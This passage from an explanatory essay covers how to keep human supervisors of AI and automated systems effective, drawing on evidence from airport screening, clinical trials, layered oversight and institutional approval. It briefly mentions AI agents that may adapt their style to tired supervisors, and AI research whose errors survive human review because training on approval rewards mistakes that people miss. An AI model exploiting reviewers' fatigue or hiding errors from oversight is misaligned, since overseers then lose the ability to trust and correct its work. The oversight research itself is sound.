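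The airport's results also show what can go wrong with planted errors. Screeners did better on the fake items than on the real ones, probably because some fakes were too easy. Their average score rose over the four years, but they may have learned to recognize the images. The scores also left out false alarms, so someone who flagged every bag would have had a perfect record. An office that plants errors should therefore count needless corrections too. Because every screener took these tests, the study shows that planted threats can measure detection, but not that they improve it.

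Someone who knows the work has to design the errors, and someone has to remove them before they do any harm. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a proposal for testing AI judgment in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy, introducing a single known error, and then comparing results under neutral instructions with results under an explicit instruction to audit. This comparison would be very informative for human supervisors too, because someone who finds the error only when told to look for one has a problem with attention, while someone who misses it even then probably lacks the knowledge. The supervisor in the bakery example would probably have missed a misread credit note under either instruction.

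Less direct measures are easier to collect. An employer can track whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, or whether overrides become rarer. Either pattern could mean that supervisors are paying less attention or that the machine has improved. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether supervisors ask for more information when more is at stake and whether agents adapt their style to tired supervisors, but neither check has been tested.

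All such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and managers may reuse the data for other purposes. Supervisors who know what is being measured can also change their behavior just to satisfy the measure. For example, a supervisor who hears that fast approvals look bad can leave each page open for a minute without reading it.

### Practice, breaks and caseload

Regular work without the machine is meant to prevent deskilling. The colonoscopy studies do not establish how quickly experts lose skill, and Mitchell and colleagues do not say how often people should practise. But they cite a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes and afterwards noticed more of the automation's failures. This suggests that practice can restore attention as well as skill, at least for a short time.

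Practising on real cases can cause errors. If a person working alone is wrong 5% of the time and the machine with its supervisor is wrong 2% of the time, doing one case in 20 by hand adds 1.5 errors per 1,000 cases. An employer can avoid this by having the supervisor work the case alone and then compare the answer with the machine's before anyone acts on it. That takes more time, but it produces a record of how well the supervisor works without help.

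Breaks and rotation are meant to prevent lapses of attention. European airport screeners may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch before resting or switching tasks. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) tested this limit in a laboratory by having 71 professional screeners inspect images for an hour. Those who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes detected threats no better than those who worked straight through, although the second group reported more distress.

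In the laboratory, at least one bag in eight contained a threat, which is far more than at an airport. Buser therefore followed screeners at a real airport for four months. Some could work for up to an hour at a time. The share of fake threats they caught fell during a session only when they had many images to inspect per minute. This suggests that limiting the number of images per minute may matter more than limiting the length of a session, and Buser thinks airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

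These results may not apply to every supervisor. A screener has to decide about each bag, which probably helps them stay alert. A safety driver on an empty road doesn't have a steady series of decisions to make, and may need a break much sooner.

Employers can also reduce the number of tasks people must review by choosing a different system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

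### Pay and authority

A supervisor who notices an error may still have good reasons to let it through. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that reward volume, rewarding good supervision, and ensuring that whoever approves an output does not benefit from its approval. Passi and Singh add that an organisation should specify who may halt an agent, revoke its access, order it to repeat the work or contest its results. It should also treat this oversight as part of the job and set aside time for it.

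There is little direct evidence about which rewards work. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on fake items, but Buser and colleagues did not study the effect. A bonus for overrides would be easy to exploit. If 50 of 1,000 outputs contain planted errors and the supervisor earns $20 for each one caught, someone who objects to every output without reading any earns $1,000. The employer can make this unprofitable by deducting at least $1.06 for each of the 950 needless objections.

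Some agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a manager's approval, a practice that Green thinks researchers should evaluate. It may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the machine easier than disagreeing. Also asking staff for written reasons in a random sample of cases where they agree would reduce the difference in effort.

### Judging first, and a traffic light

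Supervisors can also record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer, so that the answer does not influence it. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions, but it did not help in the heart-sound experiment. Recording a judgment first takes extra time, and people may dislike doing it. Even if it does not improve decisions, the record can show whether a supervisor's skill is declining.

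Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a quicker remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave one group of physicians a nudge, a small prompt meant to change behaviour without taking away any choice. All 72 physicians in the trial had AI training. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 whenever they wanted, but three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Apart from the nudge, the design resembled the team's earlier trial with GPT-4o.

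The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other AI models. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

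This is good evidence that a simple change to a screen can help, although the true effect could be quite small. It is less clear what helped, because the physicians received both parts of the nudge together and the traffic light was in effect a second opinion from three other models. The conditions also favoured the traffic light, because the researchers had planted the errors and the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When several models share a mistake, the light may turn green for a wrong answer, and a physician who has learned to trust it could then be worse off.

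### Supervision in layers

All of these remedies concern a person who reviews individual outputs. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight and argue that it needs at least two more layers of oversight.

| Layer | Example in a hospital | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist checks the AI's report on one patient | Correct the report |
| Systemic | A safety officer or developer follows results across many patients | Limit the AI to certain patients, or retrain it |
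| Compliance | A compliance officer checks whether the hospital is meeting its legal and contractual duties | Require retraining |

The systemic layer can reveal faults that no single reviewer could see. Suppose 20 radiologists each check 50 scans a week, and the AI raises a false alarm on 4% of them. Each radiologist sees an average of two false alarms a week. After an update, the rate rises to 6%, or three a week. No radiologist is likely to notice, because about a third of their weeks had three or more even before the update. But across all 1,000 scans, the weekly total rises from about 40 to about 60. At the old rate, a total that high would occur by chance less than once in 500 weeks.

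Unfairness can be hard to see in a single case. A recruiter may find a plausible reason for each rejection, even when the totals show that a hiring program rejects qualified older applicants far more often than qualified younger ones.

To count false alarms, the hospital has to determine which alarms were false, using later biopsies, follow-up scans or an independent reading of a random sample. If it treats the radiologists' approvals as the truth, it repeats the mistake of the bakery's manager. Aggregate figures also come too late for the first patients affected, so they cannot replace a person who can stop an urgent error.

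More layers can also mean that nobody feels responsible. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example and found that each of two designated overseers might leave a problem to the other. An organisation therefore has to decide who acts on which warning. A radiologist who sees something odd also needs a way to report it to the people who follow the totals.

### Should a person supervise each case at all?

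One view is that human supervision can work, and that employers should do much more to strengthen the individual supervisor. Many of the failures so far happened under conditions that made effective supervision almost impossible. Uber removed the second employee from its test cars, and Cigna's doctors reportedly had about a second per claim. These cases are weak evidence of what a skilled supervisor with enough time could do. The supervisor is also often the only person who can stop harm before it happens. Even Green, who is sceptical, expects better training and design to bring some improvement.

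The main objection to strengthening the supervisor is that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, while a better machine leaves fewer errors, which are harder to find. Green adds that perfect supervision would not make an unjust system acceptable. If police should not track people by their faces, catching every false match does not solve the problem and may make the system harder to oppose. Strengthening the supervisor makes most sense when the system's purpose is legitimate and the supervisor either has information the machine lacks or can check an answer more easily than produce one.

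**Institutional oversight.** Green would move the burden to the institution that wants to use the algorithm. A government agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it for important decisions. Some uses would be forbidden. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning rigorously tested, open to inspection and reliable enough for what is at stake.

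| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

In the top-left and bottom-right cells, the agency could give the algorithm a role only if rigorous research showed that it improved people's decisions. If the plan relied on human supervisors, the agency would also need evidence that they could supervise the algorithm effectively. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the staff who would use the algorithm, and continued monitoring after adoption. The AI Act requires no such experiments.

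The public, or an elected body, would then have to approve the agency's report. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use and get the city council's approval after a public meeting. If the system later causes harm, people can ask why the leaders adopted it, not only why a clerk failed to catch the error.

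But approval can become a formality, and councillors may understand the algorithm no better than the clerk does. The process is also slow, and people continue to make the decisions in the meantime, perhaps badly. An AI agent that changes every few months could be out of date before the council votes. Green's approach fits important public decisions and systems that change slowly, though private companies could use parts of it. Passi and Singh, for example, want organisations to secure access to an agent's records, secure the right to an independent review, and define what counts as an incident before adopting the agent.

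**Letting the machine act alone** is the natural conclusion when supervisors introduce more errors than they remove. GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it, and Claude Code's human testers added almost nothing to its classifier. Green also accepts that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

Poor results may also be a reason to improve the collaboration before abandoning it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance. It also cites work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or have a workflow designed for working with it. Most of the randomized trials used written cases or structured tasks, whereas in a clinic someone first has to find out what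 is wrong.

A more serious objection is that an organisation without reviewers may not notice when the machine gets worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. Organisations that run such systems would need another way to measure quality before they could safely remove the people. Letting the machine act alone is suitable when decisions follow clear rules, mistakes are small and reversible, and results are known soon, as with a spam filter. Someone should still monitor the overall results, and people whom the system harms need a way to complain.

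**Leaving uncheckable work to people.** *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives reasons to worry about giving AI systems work that is hard to check, in this case AI safety research. AI systems may make unfamiliar kinds of errors that reviewers would struggle to recognise. Training on human approval also tends to leave the errors that people miss, and reviewers may rush when they have a lot to check. AI research that has passed human review could therefore contain more errors than comparable human research.

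People also make mistakes in work that can't be checked, and often nobody catches them. A rule against automating such work would give up whatever a better machine could contribute, and companies that followed it might lose to those that didn't. Uncheckable work can also become checkable, as proof checkers have shown in mathematics. The case for the rule is strongest where an error could be severe, irreversible and undetected for years. Even then, a machine can do the parts that someone can check, such as the calculations for a research plan whose direction people have chosen.

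### Questions for an employer

An employer can learn a lot about its supervisors without buying anything. Vague answers to the first two questions are the most worrying.

1. Can the supervisor do a sample of this work without the machine, and who last checked?
2. Of the last 20 serious errors that someone planted, how many did the supervisor catch, and how many correct outputs did they change?
3. Which serious error would look like normal work, and what would the supervisor have to know to recognise it?
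4. How long does a proper check take, and how many cases must the supervisor finish in a day?
5. Can the supervisor stop the machine without asking anyone, and what happened to the last person who did?
6. Who compares results across all cases, using answers that come from neither the machine nor the supervisor's approvals?
7. If the machine were unavailable for a month, who could do the work?
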